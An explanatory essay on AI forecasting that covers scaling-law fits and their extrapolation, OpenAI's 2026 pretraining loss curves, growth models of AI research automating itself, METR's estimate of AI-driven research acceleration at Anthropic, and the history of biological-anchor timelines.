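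The agreement that parameters and training tokens should grow equally has held up. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant only because the exponents α and β happen to be nearly equal (0.348 and 0.366 in the refit).

### Extending a good fit

Developers use these laws to predict the loss of models larger than any they have trained. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) tested how much the data restrict such predictions. They took four published sets of training runs, fitted the loss formula in the standard way, and searched for other coefficients that matched the runs at least as well. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves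 by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

Part of that spread arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit, in one case by a wide margin. But better fitting doesn't necessarily remove the spread. On artificial data, two curves that were both within 1% of the best fit still differed by a factor of 75. Those two curves were the extremes among acceptable fits, so a typical forecast will be off by less. Still, the uncertainty is large for a field in which researchers choose the size of every model.

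A different formula doesn't obviously make extrapolation more accurate. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with an alternative that combines model size and data differently. On one full set of runs, the Chinchilla formula had an R² of 0.995, but its error far outside the fitted range was three times its error inside. The alternative cut the error inside the range by almost half but hardly reduced the error far outside it.

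The curves may also bend. Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature in the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute, and used larger models partly for that reason. Porian and colleagues also saw some curvature, although a power law plus a constant still described their well-tuned models fairly well. Poor tuning can create or hide a bend because it raises the loss of small models more than that of large ones.

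### Explanations of the exponents

Researchers disagree about whether scaling exponents in AI come from the text or from the model. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent for data from two properties of the text. One is that the correlation between two tokens falls as n^(−κ), where n is the distance between them. A model can only detect correlations stronger than the noise in its training sample, which is proportional to D^(−1/2) for D tokens of training data. The greatest distance at which it can detect them therefore grows as D^(1/(2κ)).

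Seeing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. The uncertainty that more context could still remove falls as n^(−γ). Substituting the greatest useful distance for n gives

L − E ∝ D^(−γ/(2κ))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and κ and predicted exponents of 0.185 for a collection of AI-written short stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. The models they trained on each collection matched the predictions, though the theory had no adjustable numbers. If the exponents are right, halving the excess loss takes about 42 times as much data for the stories and about 137 times as much for Wikipedia. The test covered relations across a few tens of tokens, and current models process more than 100,000 at once, so it is unclear whether the result extends to them.

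Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the scaling exponents are the same for nearly all text. On their account, the loss falls with the amount of training data, D, as D^(−1/3) because of softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. Errors from limited width (how many numbers represent each token) fall as 1/width, and errors from limited depth (the number of layers) fall as 1/depth. The number of parameters, N, is roughly proportional to width² times depth, so if width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as the cube of width and the loss from limited size falls as N^(−1/3). When N and D each grow as the square root of compute, C, the excess loss falls as C^(−1/6).

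Both exponents in the Chinchilla refit are close to 1/3, which supports the theory that exponents should be near that value. Its proponents present it as a hypothesis and suggest that both theories could hold, with exponents that depend on the text early in training and settle near 1/3 later.

Other work from 2026 doesn't settle the question. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reports that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on the model's architecture, and lists the effect of the training method as an open problem. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that exponents can change with how the network learns and how researchers prepare the data. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier work in which noisy data barely changed the exponents, and other work in which the exponents varied predictably with the data's characteristics.

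The difference in exponents matters for a forecast because a hundredfold increase in data would remove 78% of the excess loss with an exponent of 1/3, but only 48% with an exponent of 0.141.

### Changing the recipe

Each of these laws assumes a fixed recipe, meaning the architecture, the kind of data and the training method. A new recipe has its own curve. Chinchilla, for example, reached a lower loss than the 2020 advice would have given for the same compute. A law fitted to models that followed the old advice would have described them correctly without setting a limit on Chinchilla's performance.

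Even if Liu and Gore are right that no ordinary change of recipe affects the exponent, recipes can still change the power law's coefficient. They give the example of Muon, a newer optimizer that seems to speed up training by a constant factor. With an exponent of 1/6, lowering the coefficient by a third does as much as an elevenfold increase in compute (1.5^6 ≈ 11). A given improvement in the recipe therefore replaces more compute when returns to compute diminish more steeply. The exponent doesn't show how hard such improvements are to find.

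Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much changes to the training recipe helped between 2019 and 2025. For each year, they took a published model design and a public collection of text, and trained models using different combinations of the two. Because the text varied, they couldn't compare losses, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent.

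The two factors multiply to about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. This is lower than the estimates that Genewein and colleagues collected, which put algorithmic progress at a factor of about 3 a year, but Patel and Han used only public methods and very small models. Their largest training runs used about 1/59,000 of Chinchilla's compute. They think data quality may matter less for large models, which have room for mediocre text as well as good text. They also think better model designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which an experiment at this scale can't detect. Gains that depend on scale also bias estimates of the returns to software research.

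If data is the main source of progress, takeoff could be either slower or faster. Progress might stall because there is only one internet, and developers can filter it only so many times. Synthetic data, meaning text that AI produces for training, might solve that problem, but Patel and Han didn't test it. On the other hand, they report AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many improvements to data simply by training models on different datasets and comparing the results.

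### The loss curves of 2026

Developers rarely publish the losses of their best models. In November 2026, OpenAI released the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The probability that a model typically assigns to the correct token rises by 2% a year at the first rate and by 17% at the second.

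If the training recipe stays fixed and compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss should fall by less each year, because each year's growth removes the same percentage of a shrinking excess above the minimum loss. If the yearly drop doesn't shrink, the growth rate of compute, the recipe or the measurement must have changed.

Compute growth alone might explain the faster fall in loss if compute had been growing slowly before. Under a power law, log compute must grow at least seven times as fast for the loss to fall seven times as fast. If compute had been growing by 50% a year, it would need to grow 17-fold a year (1.5^7). If it had been tripling each year, it would need to grow about 2,200-fold a year, which isn't feasible. OpenAI's chart plots loss against release date, and Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that plot,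 we can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better training recipes.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that METR should have considered a mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its cofounder Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could have applied its delayed improvements and caught up on compute in a few overlapping steps. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat.

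By a rough calculation, the delay could account for most of the apparent acceleration. At the faster rate, the loss falls by about 0.12 from February to November 2026. Spread over the two years of delay as well, that is a fall of about 0.06 a year since early 2024, between two and three times the earlier rate. The earlier rate is low partly because it includes the stalled years. If the acceleration is mostly a one-off catch-up, it gives little reason to expect the fast rate to continue.

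Measurement problems could account for some of the rest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, which would hide real progress in 2024 and make the later fall look steeper. Ord also worried that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

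OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the figures to propose that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and pause at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling paper, replied with his own company's loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main caveat is that loss doesn't cover the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warns that a limit on pretraining would push developers to get more out of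 reinforcement learning, and that they could use the pause to find better ways to train.

### From loss to ability

Loss is an average over tokens, and most tokens matter little. A fall of 0.02 could mean that every correct token became 2% more likely, or that one correct token in a hundred became seven times as likely. If those few tokens are the difficult steps in a proof, the second change makes the model much more useful. Small gains in reliability also compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time completes it 61% of the time. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

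Ability can also improve with little change in loss. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's figures, loss differed little between GPT-4 and the far more capable GPT-5.2, released almost three years later.

Progress on other measures sped up during those years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so progress in other areas may not have accelerated as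 much.

In 2026 the mismatch reversed, and the loss broke its trend while two broad indices of capability did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In a research note of 5 December, METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. Loss measures prediction one token at a time, while a benchmark usually lets the model write a long answer. A forecaster relying on OpenAI's loss curve would have missed the acceleration that came with reasoning models, and the same curve in 2026 suggests a much larger acceleration than the capability indices do.

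## Models and measurements of AI research feeding on itself

Loss curves and capability indices record how fast AI has improved. To forecast a takeoff, you also need to know how each improvement changes the speed of the next one. Most models of this start from

dA/dt = k·A^p

where A is the level that AI has reached, k sets the overall pace, and p is the growth exponent. If p is 1, A grows by a steady percentage. Below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. Above 1, it climbs until A becomes infinite at a finite date, as in the growth equation for cities.

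### Where the exponent comes from

Ord shows how forecasters derive p from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make discoveries only twice as fast, because some of them do the same work or get in one another's way. β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(−β). If β is 0.5, the growth rate halves each time A quadruples.

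Jones was describing economies with human researchers, where growth fades unless their number keeps rising. AI changes this because better software can supply more researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same hardware do twice as much work. If AI does all the research, then L = C·A, where C is the amount of computing hardware. Substituting gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1 + λ − β)

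With hardware fixed, this is the original equation with p = 1 + λ − β. A gain in efficiency speeds up research by adding AI workers but slows it by using up easy ideas. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β.

The returns to software research, r, equal λ/β. If research labour, L, and efficiency, A, both grow at steady percentage rates, then under Jones's equation L^λ must grow as fast as A^β, so A grows λ/β times as fast as L. An r of 2 therefore means that efficiency doubles twice each time research labour doubles.

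Since λ > β and λ/β > 1 are the same condition, p and r always pass 1 together. Elsewhere they differ:

p = 1 + λ·(1 − 1/r)

If λ is 0.5 and r is 2, p is only 1.25. The two are easy to confuse because Ord uses the letter r for p, while other Forethought researchers use it for λ/β. Mistaking an r of 2 for a p of 2 would make a thousandfold rise seem to take less than a third of the time the model implies.

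Ord also points out that A measures efficiency, not intelligence, so the model describes a "labour explosion". He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making AI more intelligent. But even unlimited efficiency might not produce broad competence, because developers don't know how to train AI well on tasks whose results are hard to grade.

### How much a small error matters

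Suppose k is 1 and A starts at 1. The time A takes to rise by a factor of F is

t = (F^(1−p) − 1) / (1 − p)

or ln F if p is exactly 1.

| Growth exponent p | Time for a thousandfold rise | Time for a trillionfold rise | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 148 | Percentage growth keeps slowing |
| 1 | 6.9 | 28 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.1 | 5.0 | 9.4 | Infinite at time 10 |

If efficiency initially grew at a rate that would triple it every year, one unit of time would be about 11 months. A thousandfold increase would then take 9 years with an exponent of 0.9 and 4.5 years with an exponent of 1.1. A trillionfold increase would take 135 years with the lower exponent and 8.5 years with the higher one. Even that increase is below the midpoint of Forethought's estimate of how far software could improve.

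Over the first thousandfold rise, the choice of exponent changes the time by a factor of two. The initial pace, k, can matter more. In Ord's example of research that runs ten times faster, k would be 10 and every time in the table would be a tenth as long. Even with p at 0.9, the thousandfold rise would take less than a year. A forecaster who cares about the first few years should spend at least as much effort on k as on the threshold.

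By comparison, the rival exponents in the decades-long dispute over metabolic rate, 2/3 and 3/4, are only 0.083 apart. If AI researchers had narrowed p down to two values the same distance apart, 0.958 and 1.042, the thousandfold rise would take 8 units at the lower value and 6 at the higher. The trillionfold rise would take 52 units at the lower value and 16 at the higher, and only the higher value would produce a singularity.

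### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody has measured p that precisely. Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, such as staff and experimental compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects published estimates of algorithmic progress and assumes that research inputs have tripled each year. Together, these imply the following values of r, calculated as the ratio of the logarithms of the two growth factors.

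| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at small scale | 1.5× | 0.37 |
| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5× | 0.83 |
| Pretraining (2024 estimate) | 3× | 1.00 |
| All software improvements (2025 estimate) | 3.5× | 1.14 |
| All software improvements (2026 estimate) | 10× | 2.10 |

If λ is 0.5, these values correspond to growth exponents from 0.15 to 1.26, a range 13 times as wide as the gap between 2/3 and 3/4. A thousandfold rise takes more than 400 units of time at an exponent of 0.15 and about three at 1.26.

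The figure for research inputs is uncertain too. Staff numbers include people who don't do research, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs have recently grown more than threefold a year, the same progress implies a lower r. The method also assumes steady progress, so it becomes less reliable once AI starts to speed up research.

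A separate problem is that some new algorithms work better in larger training runs. Davidson (*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new model design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in small runs and 4 in large ones. If a developer discovers this design and then scales up training, the measured gain includes some benefit from the extra compute. Compute would hardly grow during a software explosion, so an r estimated from past progress would be too high.

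Davidson shows how to correct for this, again with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, so efficiency seems to have risen by a factor of 3.3. The company should instead train a model with the 2026 algorithms but only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the real gain is a factor of 2.5.

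Davidson thinks the bias is small because companies probably measure progress every few months, during which compute doesn't grow much. In the example, measuring every four months would cut the overstatement from about 33% to about 10%, if the benefits rise smoothly with scale. The bias does seem small, but even a small bias can change the forecast. With research inputs tripling each year, a gain of 3.3 implies an r of 1.10, above the threshold, while a gain of 2.5 implies an r of 0.83, below it.

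Cunningham and colleagues consider a more serious version of the problem, in which better algorithms stop helping altogether once they get too far ahead of the available compute. Capability would then stagnate until developers had more hardware. But researchers may have found so many algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to keep scaling up. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic labs do now. We can't tell from past data how well that search would go.

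### Whether scarce compute blocks the loop

Jones's equation treats research as labour alone, but AI research also requires compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, leaving 10% for final training runs. If software improves while hardware stays fixed, a company could have millions of AI researchers waiting to run experiments on the same chips.

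Suppose research effort is proportional to

L^(1/3)·E^(2/3)

where L is labour and E is experimental compute. The 1/3 is an assumption, based on an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. With experimental compute fixed, 1,000 times as much AI labour raises research effort only tenfold. For progress to accelerate, r would now have to be above 3, and none of the estimates in the table is that high.

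This may be too pessimistic, because better algorithms reduce the compute some experiments need. If an experiment only has to reach a certain level of performance, doubling algorithmic efficiency halves the compute it needs. Effective experimental compute then rises with A, just as labour does, and the threshold for r returns to 1. But if researchers can learn what they need only from experiments as large as the best models, better algorithms don't let them run more of them. Much of the disagreement over compute therefore depends on how large experiments have to be.

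It also depends on how easily extra thought can replace experiments. AI researchers might design better tests or predict more of the results in advance. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive. A cheaper first step would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

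In July 2026, METR published a small test of how an AI agent's progress depends on how much it spends. The agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, with a budget that covered both its running costs and its experiments. It found cheap improvements quickly, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors need about $2,500 for each additional 1% of speed. Since the agent could spend money on experiments, it seems to have run short of good ideas before it ran short of compute. However, this was a single run on one narrow problem, and a more capable agent might get further before levelling off.

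### Research that AI only partly automates

People still do some of the research, so research labour doesn't yet rise in proportion to software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by splitting the feedback loop into three factors. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

with each gain measured in proportional terms. In the fully automated model, the second and third factors multiply to 1, leaving the condition that r is above 1.

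Cunningham and colleagues take r to be about 1 and measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Multiplying efficiency by e, about 2.7, adds roughly 6.5 points, so each point must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

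Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI, up from close to zero in early 2025, the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, so they estimate that the real figure has been about 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, the loop would be a little under 60% as strong as it needs to be.

The fourfold figure is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says the figure could mean that AI helps as much as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now, including in meetings, and considers that very unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now produce eight times as much code per day, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to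 2 times. A twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.

The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. If algorithmic efficiency has been rising tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% a point. The average could also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points would have been worth about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues think the returns have been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

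They also describe how progress could speed up and then stall. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any compute, overall efficiency would only double. AI research could also accelerate on tasks with clear scores, such as making code run faster, while abilities that matter more to the economy improve slowly. However, better AI also brings in more revenue, which developers can spend on compute and data. That extra investment could make the loop self-sustaining even if software improvements alone would not.

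### The time it takes to go round the loop

In all the equations so far, an improvement speeds up research as soon as someone makes it. In reality, developers first have to test it, then train and deploy a new system. Ord's main contribution is to show that this delay, the generation time, determines whether a singularity is possible.

If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A can't become infinite by that date, however large the improvements are. A singularity therefore requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. For example, if the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they take two years in total. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because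 their sum is infinite.

A minimum generation time still allows very fast growth. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who speed up their own computers, so that the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. This leads to a singularity after four years. If no doubling could take less than three months, computers would be only 32 times as fast after four years, but they would then get 16 times faster every year.

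Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time for each loop of self-improvement. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but repeating that without changing the underlying model should soon stop helping. Designing a better pretraining method takes months, and developing a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. AI might greatly shorten both without bringing either close to zero.

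Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds the delay to a model that resembles an epidemic. A disease spreads if each infected person infects more than one other, and self-improvement amplifies itself if each gain in research ability produces a larger one in the next cycle. Burtsev's reproduction number is

R = χ·a / σ

where a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. In the special case of Jones's equation with full automation, χ·a is λ and σ is β when capability is the logarithm of A. The reproduction number is then simply r.

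Faster research doesn't change R in this model, so rapid progress isn't necessarily self-amplifying, and progress that is self-amplifying can look ordinary at first. The delay limits how fast the amplification can happen. If R is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 every six months, or 2.25 a year, no matter how many researchers there are. If progress gets much harder near the limits of a research approach, R eventually falls below 1 and the amplification stops until someone finds a new approach.

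Burtsev's scenarios also show that feedback can matter even when R stays below 1. Superintelligence arrives 72 years after human-level AI with no feedback, 53 years after with weak feedback that never becomes self-amplifying, and less than six months after with the strongest feedback. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths for illustration, and the strongest is thirty times the weakest, so these intervals aren't forecasts. Laboratories can also amplify one another's progress. If improvements spread easily between them, the whole industry can have an R above 1 even if no single company does.

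### What a measured exponent leaves open

Ord shows that even if researchers could measure the exponent accurately, they couldn't tell whether a singularity lay ahead, because that depends on the whole future relation between A and its growth. Suppose A has reached a million, and a 1% increase in A now raises dA/dt by about 1.07%. Both dA/dt = A^1.07 and dA/dt = A·ln A fit this measurement. The first leads to a singularity, while under the second A grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite.

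Accelerating growth does not necessarily lead to a singularity. Ord points out that if the monthly growth rate of some measure of intelligence went from 10% to 20% to 30% and continued in that pattern, growth would get faster forever without reaching a singularity, though many forecasters would expect one. He treats a local exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and suggests also tracking whether the exponent is changing and how far the generation time can fall.

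This matters less for takeoff speed than it may seem. If the two formulas above start from a million with the same growth rate, their times for the next thousandfold rise differ by at most about 3%. Their forecasts diverge much later, when A may already have reached a ceiling. A local measurement can therefore help forecast the next few years, provided that the relation doesn't change suddenly, but it can't determine what happens in the long run.

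The choice of measure can also create a singularity that means very little. If A is the average time an AI system works on a set of tasks before making a mistake, A becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes on those tasks. Measured as a success rate, the same change is just a rise to 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, which measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, could similarly become infinite while the systems still lacked important abilities.

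### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The best direct evidence comes from METR staff who worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They had access to internal surveys and data on benchmark scores, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) reports their main estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

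METR's estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

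Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but its analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

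If you look only at released models, you can also read the break in the trend as a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and otherwise steady progress at the old rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that this model may have been unusually large, in which case the speedup could be temporary. If scores normally rise ten points a year and one large model adds another ten, progress looks twice as fast that year and then returns to its old rate.

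Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster trend. Adding recent models raised the estimated acceleration factor from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This is a good reply, since a single jump can't explain continued fast progress after it, and METR's finding about compute also counts against the explanation from model size. But the reply depends on a few recent models that the public can't test, scored on an index that their developer maintains. It is reasonable to believe that progress has accelerated but remain unsure whether the factor is nearer 1.3 or 3, a range that METR considers plausible.

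Whether the true figure is just below or just above 2 matters mostly for Anthropic's own rules. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report, and that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not scientifically meaningful.

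Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR's main estimate, a doubling of speed, doesn't show that it will compound, because speed can double without p being above 1. Suppose p is 0.9 and better AI tools double k once. The growth rate doubles at once and then declines, but A must rise a further 1,024-fold before the rate returns to its original level. Progress could therefore stay well above its old pace for years without the loop sustaining its own acceleration.

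The finding is stronger evidence about k, the pace of progress, which affects the first few years most, than about p. It should change the views of forecasters who expected AI to make little difference to research this soon. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Stronger evidence about p would have to come from the next several rounds of the loop, and from tests that separate AI's contribution from those of staff and compute.

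Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Developers already hold much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and AI labour, and Davidson asks for tests of new algorithms at the previous year's scale. Ord proposes requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

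## Past forecasts from biology and the weight of an analogy

People have been using biology to forecast AI since at least the 1980s, so there is a record to check. Most of these forecasts are about when AI will match human abilities, with little about how fast it will improve afterwards. But like scaling analogies, they use a quantity measured in living things to make predictions about machines.

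### Cotra's biological anchors

The most detailed of these forecasts is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Human brains show that general intelligence is possible, so she used the computation that went into "training" a brain to estimate how much a machine would need. What counts as a brain's training is unclear, so she tried six answers, called anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* gives the median estimate for each and the weight she put on it.

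| Anchor | Source of the estimate | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network, quick feedback | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized neural network, slower feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
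| Long horizon | A brain-sized neural network, very slow feedback | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The horizon is the amount of experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It runs from one second to 17 minutes for the short anchor, up to 12 days for the medium one, and up to 32 years for the long one. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% probability to all six estimates being far too low.

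She then estimated when developers could afford this much computation. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that spending would double every two years after 2025, up to a limit. These assumptions gave a probability of about 8% that developers could afford it by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

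In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, mainly because she had changed her view of what the AI would need to do. She had been picturing AI that could do nearly all scientific work, but came to think that automating AI research would be enough, since the rest would soon follow.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky argues that forecasting AI from biology never works. His first example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a human brain performs about 10^13 operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010 and human-level AI to arrive at the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow.

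On Yudkowsky's account, AI's arrival date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate only the first of these. The brain shows roughly how much computing power evolution's methods needed, but engineers need less as they learn more, and biology doesn't show how quickly their requirement falls.

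Yudkowsky adds that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AI for the year in which computers could first draw 20 watts. We can see that this is silly because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. They also use computation differently, and Yudkowsky thinks that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we understand this difference less well.

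The 20-watt example is a little unfair. Training language models with more computation has improved them very consistently, while using more electricity to do the same computation wouldn't improve them at all. Computation is therefore relevant, but Yudkowsky is right that this doesn't establish how much of it is enough.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report is mainly useful for setting a rough upper bound. If developers can afford a brute-force method by some date, they will probably have built transformative AI by then, using either that method or a cheaper one. This argument holds even if developers don't copy the brain, provided the brute-force method works, which Yudkowsky doubted. Even the evolution anchor may be too low to be a safe bound. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out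 that a developer who reran evolution would also have to simulate the environments in which animals evolved.

An upper bound should normally be later than the best guess, but Cotra treated her figures as a rough central estimate because she thought other obstacles, such as missing data or regulation, could also cause delays. That is a judgement about engineering and politics, and the anchors give no evidence for it.

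### How the forecast has fared

In February 2026, Scott Alexander compared the forecast with actual events in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in Astral Codex Ten. Cotra's model and Davidson's 2023 update of it predicted that effective compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but the actual factor was 10.7. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra had estimated at about 30% a year but was actually about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and had acknowledged spending less time on this number than on the others.

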